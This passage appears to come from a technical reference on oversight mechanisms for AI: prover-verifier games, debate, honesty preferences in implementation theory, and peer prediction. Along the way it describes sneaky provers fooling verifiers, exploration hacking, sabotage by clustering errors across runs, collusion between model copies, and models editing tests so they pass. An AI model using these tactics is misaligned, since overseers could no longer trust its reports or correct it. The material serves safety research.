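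2. A commitment with a loss above 0 is therefore not optimal. This rules out the verifier that ignores messages, whose loss is 0.693.
3. So the verifier's loss is 0 in every equilibrium, which means that it accepts all true claims and rejects all false ones.
4. It rejects the false claims even though the prover is choosing its most convincing message, so no other message would have fooled it. The protocol is complete and sound.

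In the simultaneous game, a verifier considering a switch to v* has to take the prover's useless messages as given, whereas a verifier that commits first can count on the prover changing its messages in response.

The proof works only if the prover responds in the verifier's favour when indifferent, and with this loss function the prover may well be indifferent. Under v*, the prover's loss on a false claim is infinite whatever it sends. If the prover chooses its strategy before seeing the instance, its average loss is infinite too, so it has no reason to send valid proofs for the true claims. The problem does not arise if the prover moves after seeing the instance, or if the loss is bounded. It is also nearly eliminated if the verifier always leaves "yes" a small probability ε, which adds −ln(1 − ε) to the verifier's own loss, or about 0.01 when ε = 0.01.

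Exact optimization also matters. Suppose one false claim makes up a thousandth of all instances, and some message leads the verifier to give it a 0.5 probability of being true. This adds only about 0.0007 to the verifier's average loss, so a verifier trained to within 0.001 of the optimum could still have this weakness. Anil and colleagues say that approximate equilibria need more work and warn against deploying systems before they have reached an equilibrium.

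The last requirement is that the prover can find the proofs. If a true claim has a valid proof that no feasible prover can produce, a verifier committed to v* will reject the claim and might do better with a less strict rule.

### What gradient descent finds

Even when bad equilibria exist, training may avoid them. Anil and colleagues analyse a case simple enough to solve, the binary erasure channel. The instance is a single bit, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover's objective is to make the verifier output 1. The prover can always send one of several neutral tokens, but it can send "1" only when the bit is 1 and "0" only when the bit is 0. The token "1" is evidence in Ben-Porath and Lipman's sense because it is available in only one state.

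They prove that gradient descent on both players leads to the good protocol from any starting point where the prover uses every available token with positive probability. The verifier must learn much faster than the prover, and a small penalty keeps it from becoming completely certain. The verifier soon learns to trust "1", so the prover sends it more often when the bit is 1. Neutral tokens then come mostly from cases where the bit is 0, so the verifier trusts them less. If the prover sends a neutral token 10% of the time when the bit is 1 and 90% of the time when it is 0, the probability that the bit is 1 given a neutral token is only 0.1. This gives the prover even more reason to send "1" when it can, until it always does.

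If the prover instead accounts for the verifier's reaction, the same calculation gives the opposite result. Each honest "1" makes the neutral tokens less convincing, so the prover ends up sending only neutral tokens.

The uninformative equilibrium still exists in the simultaneous version, because if the prover never sends "1", the verifier never learns what it means. But the starting condition rules this out, and even rare use of "1" is enough to start the process. This is encouraging, although the verifier here only has to learn the meaning of one token. A verifier that first has to learn how to check a proof could take much longer to find the messages useful, and the theorem does not cover that case.

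The paper's practical advice suggests that the coordination problem does come up. Anil and colleagues found that updating the verifier several times per prover update helped stop the verifier from ignoring messages early in training. They also recommend pretraining the prover to solve the task, so that its first messages are likely to contain something useful.

Their experiments looked for Nash equilibria because verifier-led ones take a lot of computation to find. They then tested whether the result was also a verifier-led equilibrium by freezing the verifier and either training the prover further against it or using a separate optimizer to search for the most convincing message. If neither method can fool the frozen verifier, the verifier may be able to commit safely to its rule.

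On the erasure channel, the frozen verifier accepted all true claims and rejected all false ones under both attacks. A comparison verifier, trained with a prover that always wanted the correct answer, accepted every false claim. In a second task, a 10 × 10 image contained a red or blue plus sign, and the prover always argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could inspect only parts of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look, and it learned to check the colour there. It rejected all false claims from the retrained prover and 99% of those with directly optimized messages, while the comparison verifier again rejected none. These figures are for the best checkpoint from four training runs, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training.

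### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) applies the idea to language models. The verifier judges a written solution to a problem instead of a claim about the problem. One model is prompted to play either a helpful prover, which should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or a sneaky prover, which should write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

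The prover's reward has to satisfy two conditions. First, any solution that fits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) must earn more than any solution that does not. Second, among solutions that fit the role, those the verifier scores higher must earn more. A sneaky prover therefore earns more for a wrong solution that is rejected than for a right one that is accepted, so the verifier always has wrong solutions to learn from.

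Their Theorem 1 states that a verifier and a helpful prover form a complete and sound protocol exactly when they are part of a verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium. This is full implementation, and it again depends on the order of commitment, with the verifier committing first. The proof assumes that the provers can use any deterministic strategy and that a verifier with zero loss exists. Since the two roles earn separate, finite rewards, the helpful prover always has a reason to be convincing, so the problem of the indifferent prover does not arise.

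Without commitment, the coordination problem can return in a new form, by the reference's own reasoning. Suppose solutions can be written in a detailed style that the verifier could learn to check or a terse style that it could not. If both provers write tersely, the verifier can only score every solution at 0.5. It has never seen a detailed solution, so it may score those at 0.5 too. The helpful prover then gains nothing by writing in detail, and the verifier gains nothing by learning to check detailed solutions.

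Kirchner and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems with known answers. In each round, they first trained a new verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then used reinforcement learning to train the prover against this fixed verifier. Fixing the verifier before training the prover imitates commitment. Including the initial prover's solutions in each round also helps against the coordination problem just described, because that prover had learned from human-written maths and its solutions were easy to follow.

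The sneaky prover needed more training in each round to find convincing wrong solutions. With a verifier that had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, after the first round none of three separate attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps. With a thousandth of the compute, two of the attacks kept succeeding until the fifth round. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused both failures.

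They also asked 75 people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, and collected 15,983 judgements. When the researchers trained a prover only to give correct answers, people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. Over the rounds of training with a verifier, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, ending at about the level they had reached with the initial model. However, the helpful prover was less accurate at maths than the prover trained only for correctness. People also seemed to find the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed.

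The choice of reward affected what the verifier learned. The most successful version departs from the theorem's conditions by giving the same penalty to every solution with a below-average score, whether or not it fits the prover's role. A version closer to the theorem worked less well. Its two provers developed such different styles that a small classifier could easily tell them apart. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. If so, training led to a rule that is not an equilibrium, because the sneaky prover could gain by copying the helpful prover's style.

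The method needs a known correct answer for every training problem. For it to work on questions that nobody can answer independently, the verifier's skill must carry over from problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether it does.

### When the verifier makes errors

The theorems so far assume that a perfect verifier is possible. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that a verifier that must never accept a false claim can handle only problems in NP, the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. Verifiers that ask several rounds of questions and are allowed a small chance of error can handle every problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate can handle when the judge is an algorithm.

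When errors are allowed, Hammond and Adam-Day call a protocol valid if its two worst error rates add up to less than 1. These are the highest probability of rejecting a true claim and the highest probability, whatever the prover does, of accepting a false one. They argue that, under this definition, being a verifier-led equilibrium of Anil and colleagues' game is neither necessary nor sufficient for being valid.

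Their example supports the first half. A prover can be part of a valid protocol without making the best attempt to fool the verifier, so it may gain by switching strategies. The example for the second half appears to contain a mistake. With the strategies as printed, the verifier's best commitment is to mix two of its rules equally, which is a valid protocol.

A simpler example, also constructed for this reference, shows that their conclusion is right. Suppose a common true claim makes up 80% of instances, a rare true claim 10% and a false claim 10%. The prover's messages make no difference. The verifier can accept everything, reject everything, accept only the common true claim or accept only the rare true claim, and it can randomize among these rules.

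| Verifier's mixture | Accepts common true claim | Accepts rare true claim | Accepts false claim | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half "only the common one", half "everything" | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.139 |
| Half "only the common one", half "only the rare one" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.624 |

The first mixture has the lowest possible average loss, so it is the verifier's equilibrium commitment. Its worst error rates add up to 1, so it is not valid and cannot distinguish the rare true claim from the false one. The second mixture is valid but has a much higher average loss. Because the loss is averaged, the verifier gives up accuracy on rare claims to do better on common ones.

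Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replace average losses with worst-case ones. In their protocol, nip, the players exchange messages over several rounds, and the verifier tries to minimize the sum of its two worst error rates. They prove that a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-led equilibrium of this game. Their definition of equilibrium also guards against an indifferent prover, because the verifier judges each commitment by the prover's reply that is worst for the verifier.

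The result is weaker than it may sound, because Hammond and Adam-Day set the tolerance for "approximate" to match the definition of validity. A verifier that accepts true claims 50% of the time and false ones 45% of the time counts as valid. By the reference's own estimate, telling a true claim from a false one with 99% confidence would take about 2,200 independent runs. That may be impractical when each run uses an expensive model.

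Finding these equilibria is also hard. Theory suggests that the prover should learn much faster than the verifier, so that each version of the verifier faces something close to the best reply. On the erasure channel problem, Anil and colleagues did the opposite. The full method requires a calculation that is infeasible for large networks, and Hammond and Adam-Day's own experiments use simpler training.

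In one of those experiments, GPT-4o provers and GPT-4o-mini verifiers judged whether Python programs met their specifications. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, nip and a version with two separate provers raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone, the largest gains among the protocols tested. Most protocols also reduced the share of programs on which the verifier was wrong in all ten attempts. The verifier trained alone became much more accurate after a later correction to the training method, so part of its original disadvantage came from training. Comparing these results with Kirchner and colleagues' gives some evidence that letting the verifier ask questions helps, but the two studies used different tasks and training methods.

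### Paying provers to check each other

A designer can also change the payoffs. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017) studies provers that maximise their own payoffs and are neither a team nor direct opponents. The verifier follows fixed rules, so only the provers' incentives need analysing.

In their introductory example, the verifier wants to know whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. If the first prover says no, it earns $1. If it says yes, it must supply a colouring, and the second prover then says whether the colouring is valid. If the second prover agrees, it earns $1 and the first earns $2. If it objects, it must name a link whose ends match, and the verifier checks only that link. If the objection is correct, the second prover earns $2 and the first earns nothing. If it is false,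 the first prover earns $2 and the second earns nothing.

Chen and colleagues reason backwards from the last move. The second prover earns more by exposing an invalid colouring ($2) than by approving it ($1), and more by approving a valid one ($1) than by objecting ($0). Knowing this, the first prover supplies a valid colouring if there is one and otherwise says that none exists.

According to the reference's own check, the example does not need backward reasoning. A valid colouring earns the first prover $2 whatever the second does. In any Nash equilibrium, the second prover objects to every invalid colouring that the first sends with positive probability, because not objecting would lose it money. The first prover therefore earns nothing from an invalid colouring, so every Nash equilibrium gives the right answer.

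That holds only if the provers care only about their own payments. Suppose each also values the other's payment with weight κ, as copies of one model might. Exposing an invalid colouring is worth 2 to the second prover, and approving it is worth 1 + 2κ. If κ is above 1/2, the second prover prefers to approve, so the first prover can profitably lie. A zero-sum debate still works for any κ below 1 if the debaters optimize exactly.

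For harder problems, Nash equilibrium no longer guarantees a correct answer. In another of their protocols, the first prover answers yes or no. After a "no", both provers earn 1/2. After a "yes", the verifier questions them separately, and each earns 1 if their answers pass its test and −1 if not. The coordination problem now arises between the two provers. Suppose the true answer is yes, but each prover expects the other to answer the questions with nonsense. If neither can pass the test alone, the first prover says no and takes 1/2.

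Chen and colleagues exclude it through their solution concept. They first require each prover's plan to be a best reply at every point in the game, even at points that play never reaches, and whatever the prover believes about earlier moves. Then, working backwards, they keep only the equilibria that, in each part of the game, give every prover involved at least as much as any other remaining equilibrium of that part. A protocol succeeds if such an equilibrium exists and all such equilibria lead to the right answer. This is full implementation, but only under the assumption that provers coordinate on the equilibrium they all prefer. That assumption is plausible in the questioning protocol, because both provers earn more by passing the test. The same approach would not help in Anil and colleagues' game, where the prover prefers the bad equilibrium.

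They also measure how much a prover has to care about money for the result to hold. A protocol has a utility gap of α if, whenever the answer is wrong, play reaches some part of the game where a prover has departed from the intended equilibrium and loses more than 1/α by doing so. For the questioning protocol α is 6/5, so the loss is more than 5/6 on a payment scale from −1 to 1. Allowing α to grow exponentially with the size of the question lets the verifier solve a larger class of problems. But the verifier can then solve them by asking questions almost at random, so a dishonest answer changes the expected payment by an exponentially small amount.

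## Is it the correct verdict or the honest strategy that a protocol implements?

Partial and full implementation both depend on whether a mechanism's equilibria give the outcome f(θ), whatever messages the players send. In an oversight protocol the outcome is the verdict, so the verdict can be correct in every equilibrium even if one of the AI systems lies in many of them.

Besides a correct verdict, a designer may want the system's own answer to be correct. A more demanding aim is honest conduct, which requires the system to answer correctly and to argue only with claims it believes. Suppose a program is unsafe because it leaks passwords. If A calls it safe and B shows the judge the leak, the verdict is correct but A's answer is wrong. If A calls it unsafe and cites a bug it made up as evidence, the verdict and A's answer may both be correct, but A has argued dishonestly.

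### Why the losing debater has no reason to be honest

In the simplest doubly-efficient debate, A supports a claim by writing out a computation, and B names one step for the judge to check. If the claim is false, an honest B always wins. A therefore earns zero whether it forges a careful transcript, writes nonsense or admits that the claim is false. Li and colleagues prove a soundness guarantee with almost the same effect, because an honest B wins against a false claim with overwhelming probability whatever A does.

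Suppose the computation has 20 steps, each with a yes-or-no result, and the right final answer is "no". A can write 2¹⁹ = 524,288 different transcripts that end in "yes", each with at least one error that an honest B finds. Any of these transcripts, paired with an honest B, is a Nash equilibrium, because A loses whatever it does and B already wins with certainty. The verdict is correct in all 524,288 equilibria even though A lies. The count is this report's own. When the claim is true and A is honest, B is similarly indifferent between its strategies because it loses whatever it does.

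If every strategy earns the same reward on a question, training on that question does not push A towards honesty or away from it. A then behaves according to what it learned from other questions, including those where arguing hard for "yes" was rewarded. The rewards are equal only if B catches every lie. If B catches a lie only 90% of the time, lying earns 0.1 on average and conceding earns nothing, so training favours the most convincing lies. In the version of the protocol for human judgements that vary, the guarantee allows a liar to win up to 40% of the time even against an honest B.

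In prover–verifier games, completeness and soundness describe what the verifier accepts. A sound verifier rejects a false claim whatever the prover sends, so again the prover has no reason to prefer an honest message. In the experiment with coloured plus signs, the prover argued for "blue" on every image, and the verifier learned to check the claim. If half of the pluses are red, half of the prover's claims are false even though a perfect verifier is right every time. In the game with helpful and sneaky provers, the designer rewards the sneaky prover for writing wrong solutions.

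### Paying a debater to concede

A designer can break the tie by rewarding concessions. The following derivation is original to this report. A may concede before the debate starts, in which case A receives r and B receives 1 − r. The two rewards still add up to 1, so the debaters' interests remain opposed. The designer sets r between the soundness s and the completeness c.

If the claim is true, A can get at least c by debating honestly, so it does not concede. If the claim is false, A would debate it only if it expected at least r, but B could then switch to debating honestly and limit A to s, which is less than r. So A concedes every false claim in every exact equilibrium. If neither side can gain more than e by changing its strategy, A debates a false claim with probability at most 2e/(r − s) and concedes a true one with probability at most e/(c − r). With c = 3/5, s = 2/5, r = 1/2 and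 e = 0.005, these bounds are 10% and 5%.

The colouring protocol in the previous section has a payment of this kind, since the first prover earns $1 for saying that no colouring exists and nothing for giving an invalid colouring. Prover-estimator debate and the protocol with a limit on sensitivity let A choose its own answer, and their guarantees cover that answer.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, exact equilibrium also rules out false subclaims, by this reference's own deduction. An honest A with a stable decomposition always wins, so A must win with certainty in any exact equilibrium. If A sometimes misstated a subclaim, B could sometimes win by picking a subclaim at random and then continuing with the prescribed sampling. But ruling out false subclaims this way depends on near-perfect optimization. With 99 subclaims per level, ρ = 4 and d = 3, B's strategy guarantees only a 1 in 1,584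 chance of exposing one false subclaim. To keep false first-level subclaims to 10% of debates, e would have to be at most about 0.00003, compared with 0.0008 for keeping wrong answers to 10%.

Holland and colleagues argue that even an honest debate that reaches the correct verdict can serve other unwanted aims, because a debater can choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

### From the debate to deployment

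If people use a protocol only to answer questions, and act only on its verdicts, a correct verdict is enough. It doesn't matter that A lied if the judge ruled against it.

If a developer trains A through debate and then deploys it alone, the outcome becomes whatever A says or does. This is a new mechanism with a different function g, so a theorem about the debate's equilibria does not apply to it. The prover that always argued for "blue" would be wrong about every red plus if someone asked it directly.

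*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to get from one to the other. A safety case gives a developer's reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system carries an acceptable risk. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. The sketch defines honesty as outputting correct answers, so its target is the answer rather than honest conduct in general.

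The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In every such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate does not rise above a slightly higher limit ε.
4. At that error rate, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim is full implementation with a small allowance for errors, and the debate theorems mainly concern this claim. It also requires human judgement to be reliable enough and the arguments to lead to the truth. For instance, a dishonest debater might define the same term differently in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only one of them would not notice.

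The first claim concerns training, where the main worry is exploration hacking: a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it wants to hide from people. Buhl and colleagues would need evidence that the systems are not forgoing large rewards in this way, and they say that nobody yet knows how to get it robustly. One of their ideas is to freeze A and train B further. They would count it as evidence against exploration hacking if A's reward did not fall much. But this tests only whether B can gain by changing its strategy. A could still be avoiding a strategy that would earn it more.

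To support the third claim, the developer keeps the debate running after deployment. Other copies of the agent debate its every answer and action, and the developer regularly retrains the system on the results. The agent therefore always has an opponent and faces the same pressure towards correct answers as in training. A separately trained checker also debates the finished paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time.

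Retraining comes after the mistake, so the fourth claim has to bound the damage from the remaining mistakes. Let L be the largest possible loss from a single bad decision, k the delay before retraining and T the number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues bound the total loss at order Lk√T + Lε′T. The first term covers the delay in correcting new errors, and its average per decision shrinks as T grows. The second covers errors that the debate never catches, and it grows in proportion to T.

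An average error rate gives little information about how errors cluster. Suppose, using this report's own illustrative figures, that each run involves 1,000 actions, sabotage takes 30 bad ones, and the error rate is 1%. If errors were independent, the chance of 30 in one run would be below one in a million. But over 100 runs, a 1% rate allows 1,000 bad actions, enough to sabotage 33 runs if the agent concentrates them. Buhl and colleagues recognise in general terms that their argument fails if runs can coordinate, and resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent that.

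If a few mistakes could be catastrophic, the third and fourth claims both fail. The developer would then need to show that the system's good behaviour in training will continue afterwards. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly, arguing that they depart from practice in established safety-critical industries, where a safety case guides the handling of hazards throughout a system's life. Continued debate during deployment partly answers that criticism, although here too most of the work is justifying an existing system.

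### Players who prefer the truth when it costs them nothing

Some results in implementation theory do use honesty directly. They assume that players slightly prefer telling the truth, which removes many of the limits described in earlier sections. *Honesty-Proof Implementation* (Matsushima, 2002) considers target rules that depend on facts other than the players' preferences, such as whether a program is safe. In the standard model, where players care only about outcomes, no mechanism can implement such rules. If players also prefer honesty when outcomes are equal, all of them know the state, and the designer can impose small fines, every rule can be implemented.

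The most widely used definition of partial honesty comes from *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals* (Dutta and Sen, 2011). A partially honest player strictly prefers reporting the state truthfully to lying whenever, given what the others report, the truth leads to an outcome at least as good for that player. If lying leads to a better outcome, the player lies. The preference for honesty can be arbitrarily weak because it only breaks ties.

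Their main theorem assumes at least three players, at least one of whom is partially honest. The designer does not need to know which one. Every rule that satisfies no veto power can then be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium, even if it is not monotonic. In the mechanism, each player announces a state, an outcome and an integer. If all players, or all but one, announce the same state and the same outcome, and that outcome is right in that state, it takes effect. Otherwise, the player with the highest integer chooses the outcome.

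Suppose everyone announces the same false state. A single dissenter has no effect on the outcome, so the partially honest player prefers to switch to the truth, and the shared lie is no longer an equilibrium. A whistle-blower in Maskin's mechanism needs the prospect of a better outcome, but a partially honest player will report the truth even if the outcome stays the same. Because which report is true depends on the state, this player's preferences over reports change with the state even if its preferences over outcomes never do. As in Maskin's mechanism, the no-veto-power condition ensures that any equilibrium without a consensus still produces a correct outcome.

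This theorem still guarantees only outcomes. Dutta and Sen also guarantee honest messages by assuming that all players are partially honest and that the designer can set each player's outcome separately. Consider three AI systems, each of which cares about its own reward but not the others'. If all three reports agree, each system earns 1. If two agree, the lone dissenter earns 1 and the others earn 0. If all three differ, each earns 0. No system can change its own reward by changing its report, so even the slightest preference for honesty makes truthful reporting strictly dominant. Without that preference, three different reports are an equilibrium in every state.

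In this example, the designer could just as well pay one system a fixed amount and ask it for the truth. The theory becomes more useful when the systems also have preferences about the verdict, or when some have no preference for honesty.

### One honest player and a fine for the other

*Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Holden, Kartik and Tercieux, 2012) shows how one player's slight preference for honesty can lead another to report truthfully. Player 1's report determines the outcome, and player 1 pays a fine if player 2's report differs from it. Player 2's report has no other effect.

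Suppose a piece of code is unsafe, but two AI systems both want the verdict "safe", which is worth 1 to each. The fine is 1.5, and system 2 values telling the truth at 0.001. These numbers are invented. The first payoff in each cell is system 1's.

| | System 2 reports "unsafe" | System 2 reports "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 reports "unsafe" | 0, 0.001 | −1.5, 0 |
| System 1 reports "safe" | −0.5, 1.001 | 1, 1 |

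System 2 cannot change the verdict, so it always earns 0.001 more by reporting "unsafe". System 1 can work out that system 2 will do so. If system 1 lies, it gets the verdict it wants but pays the fine, for a total of −0.5, so it tells the truth and gets 0. Both systems report honestly even though both want the wrong verdict. If system 2 did not care about honesty, both reporting "safe" would also be an equilibrium.

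Holden and colleagues prove that this works for every target rule with two or more players, as long as the designer can punish player 1 without affecting player 2, a condition they call separable punishment. Truthful reporting is then the only behaviour that survives two rounds of deleting strictly dominated strategies. Dutta and Sen found that two-player implementation remains restricted even if both players are partially honest, because the designer still needs an outcome that deters both possible liars when their reports conflict. Dutta and Sen also conjectured that no similarly simple mechanism would work for two players under a stronger version of their own condition, which Holden and colleagues' theorem disproves.

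The results differ in who has to be honest:

| Result | Who prefers honesty | Players | What the designer needs | What every solution gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and Sen, main theorem | at least one, identity unknown | three or more | no veto power and an integer game | the right outcome |
| Dutta and Sen, separate outcomes | all | three or more | control over each player's outcome | the right outcome and honest reports |
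| Holden and colleagues | one, whom the designer can identify | two or more | separable punishment | the right outcome and honest reports |

Matsushima (2008), in *Role of honesty in full implementation*, also found that a slight dislike of lying is enough to remove unwanted equilibria. According to Dutta and Sen, his results cover every target rule when there are three or more players who all know the state, each of them slightly dislikes lying, and the designer can impose small fines.

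Dutta and Sen show that their main result holds even when it is uncertain whether any player is honest. It is enough for one player to be partially honest with any probability above zero, even if everyone else is purely self-interested. Suppose all the self-interested players agree on a lie. If the player who may be honest is honest, it tells the truth, and only one more dissent is needed to start the integer game. Any other player can therefore dissent with a high integer and sometimes choose the outcome, and it loses nothing if the first player turns out not to be honest. The lie can persist only if all these other players already have their favourite outcome, and no veto power implies that this outcome is correct.

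### Can a developer assume that a trained model has this preference?

Such a weak assumption seems easy to meet. A developer who has trained a model to answer truthfully might expect it to keep at least a slight preference for honesty when dishonesty earns the same reward. That preference would also solve the losing debater's problem, because a partially honest debater concedes if every strategy earns zero on a false claim.

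However, the theorems rely on exact optimization. In the payoff table above, system 2 would gain only 0.001 by telling the truth, so both systems reporting "safe" is an approximate equilibrium for any e of 0.001 or more. If training stops within 0.01 of the optimum, a preference this small may have no effect, and neither may a player who is honest with probability 0.001. If a liar can win 40% of debates, a preference for conceding must exceed 0.4 to outweigh the expected reward from lying.

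Shared interests are a more serious problem. Holden and colleagues' result is robust to many small changes in preferences, but only if player 2 does not care about player 1's fine. Suppose system 2 values system 1's payoff with weight κ. When system 1 lies, system 2's telling the truth lowers system 1's payoff by 1.5 and raises system 2's own by only 0.001. If κ is above about 0.0007, system 2 prefers to join the lie. Two copies of one model could easily care about each other that much. Needing only one honest player out of three also helps less when the players are copies, because training affected their honesty in the same way.

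Recent evidence on trained models gives little support for treating honesty as a fixed trait. Li and colleagues note that AI systems often cheat in slightly misconfigured programming environments, for example by editing tests so they always pass. They also cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which some systems went on to act dishonestly and harmfully in settings unrelated to programming. A preference for honesty that a protocol relies on can therefore change during training, and flawed rewards in one setting may weaken it in others. Buhl and colleagues assume no such preference. They treat every remaining error as if a system determined to cause harm had chosen it, and they consider that the model simulating the human judge might collude with the debater.

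A model may also be honest in only some kinds of statement. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2018), in *Treading a fine line*, study players who feel bound to tell the truth about only some of the facts the designer asks for. A model might similarly refuse to misquote a document but exaggerate its confidence in an argument.

A developer could try to measure a model's preference for honesty before relying on it. The developer could offer the model increasing rewards for false answers to questions with known answers, and record the reward at which it begins to lie. Comparing that reward with the training method's approximation error would indicate whether the preference is large enough to matter. But a model that recognises the test could refuse the reward and lie later, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

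## Do schemes in which AI systems score one another have bad equilibria?

Debate and prover–verifier games give a judge or verifier something to check, but the answers to some questions are impossible or impractical to check. For such questions, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005, a family of schemes that pay each participant according to how well its report predicts another participant's report. The designer therefore doesn't need to know the right answer.

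### Scoring a report by what it predicts

*Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, explains the idea with a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. At an A house, each child gets M&M's with probability 0.2 and gummy bears otherwise. At a B house, the probability of M&M's is 0.7. Each child sees only their own sweets. A clown then asks the children what they got and pays them according to their answers, which he cannot check.

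A child's own sweets tell it something about what the others got. By Bayes' rule, a child with M&M's should think another child has M&M's too with probability 0.59. For a child with gummy bears, that probability is 0.34. The clown can therefore convert each report into a prediction b, which gives probability b(k) to another child reporting k. If the other child does report k, the quadratic score is

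Q(b, k) = 2b(k) − Σⱼ b(j)².

Suppose the child's actual belief is p. Its expected score is then

Σⱼ p(j)² − Σⱼ (p(j) − b(j))².

The first sum does not depend on the report. The second is the squared distance between the prediction and the belief, so the child does best when the two coincide. These are the scores in the Halloween story, by the reference's own calculation:

| Own report | Other child reports M&M's | Other child reports gummy bears |
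|---|---|---|
| M&M's | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Gummy bears | 0.12 | 0.77 |

If the others are honest, a child with M&M's expects a score of 0.52 from telling the truth and 0.39 from lying, and a child with gummy bears expects 0.55 and 0.43. Telling the truth is therefore an equilibrium, with an average score of 0.54.

### Equilibria without information

If every child says "gummy bears" regardless of what it got, each scores 0.77, and a child that switched alone would score 0.31. If every child says "M&M's", each scores 0.66, and a child that switched alone would score 0.12. Both are equilibria in which the children score higher than if they all told the truth, and the clown learns nothing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes this as a general defect of early peer-prediction schemes.

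Changing the scoring rule cannot completely remove the defect. As Gao and colleagues point out, the scheme compares reports only with each other, never with the truth. The following argument is the reference's own. Suppose payments depend only on the reports, the players care only about payments, and each has finitely many possible reports. If the players had no private information, the game would still have an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, perhaps one in which they randomize. This uninformative equilibrium remains when the players do have private information. As long as the others ignore theirs, a player's own information does not help it predict their reports, so it has no reason to use it. Therefore, no scheme of this kind can fully implement truthful reporting.

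This is another form of the problem of two debaters who can only talk. Checks against the truth would help, but peer prediction is meant for cases where such checks are unavailable or rare.

### Paying the truth best

Since the bad equilibria cannot all be removed, much of the later work tries to reduce the rewards participants earn in them. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) considers workers who each rate many items as good or bad, possibly without looking at them. Its scheme rewards a worker for agreeing with another worker on the same item, then subtracts the agreement expected from how often each of them says "good" on other items.

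In a hypothetical example, half the items are good, and a worker who makes an effort rates an item correctly with probability 0.8. Two honest workers agree on the same item with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. They would agree on different items half the time, so each expects a score of 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. Two workers who always say "good" agree every time, whether the items are the same or different, so each gets 1 − 1 = 0.

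Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any worker more, even if the workers randomize or treat items differently. But always saying "good" is also an equilibrium. If one worker always says "good", every strategy earns the other zero, so the other has no reason to look at the items. Reporting the opposite of what one saw is an equilibrium too. Two workers who both do this agree as often as two honest ones, so each again gets 0.18. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) confirms that the scheme has an untruthful equilibrium paying as much as honest reporting.

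Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck generalised this approach by paying for the mutual information between reports, a measure of how much one report reveals about the other. Garbling a report cannot raise its mutual information with another report, so again no equilibrium pays more than honesty. Swapping the labels leaves mutual information unchanged, so consistent lying pays as much as honesty here too.

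The guarantee is stronger if there is any chance that a trusted, competent worker also rates each item. Dasgupta and Ghosh say that honest effort is then "essentially the only equilibrium", even if the scheme cannot tell who the trusted worker is. The qualifier "essentially" is needed because another equilibrium can survive. In the example above, suppose a worker's report is compared with a trusted one with probability τ, and everyone else reports the opposite of what they saw. Reporting the opposite then earns 0.18 × (1 − 2τ) on average, and honesty earns the negative of that. By this reference's own calculation, the inverted equilibrium survives whenever τ is below 1/2. The trusted worker still gives the others a reason to look at the items, provided the rewards are large enough to cover the effort.

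Whether honest reporting earns the most also depends on what else the participants can see. Suppose the items are essays, half of them long, and length has nothing to do with quality. Workers who report "good" for every long essay and "bad" for every short one always agree when they grade the same essay, and agree half the time when they grade different ones. Each gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, nearly three times what they would get by reporting honestly. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves results of this type for several peer-prediction schemes. When effort is free and nobody checks the reports, participants can do better by coordinating on a low-quality signal than by honestly reporting a noisier, high-quality one. Copies of one AI model probably share many such signals, including the same mistakes.

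### What people did

In 2014, Gao and colleagues turned the Halloween story into an online game. They recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and told them that any claim was acceptable. The main experiment had 1,988 players in 861 games. In the first four versions, groups of three or four strangers played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not communicate, but after each round they saw a summary of what the others had claimed. Each player received $1.00 plus their average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50.

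The versions differed in how well coordination paid:

| Version | Players | Expected reward if all are honest | Reward if all claim the same | Games that ended in a fixed pattern of claims | Games that ended honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
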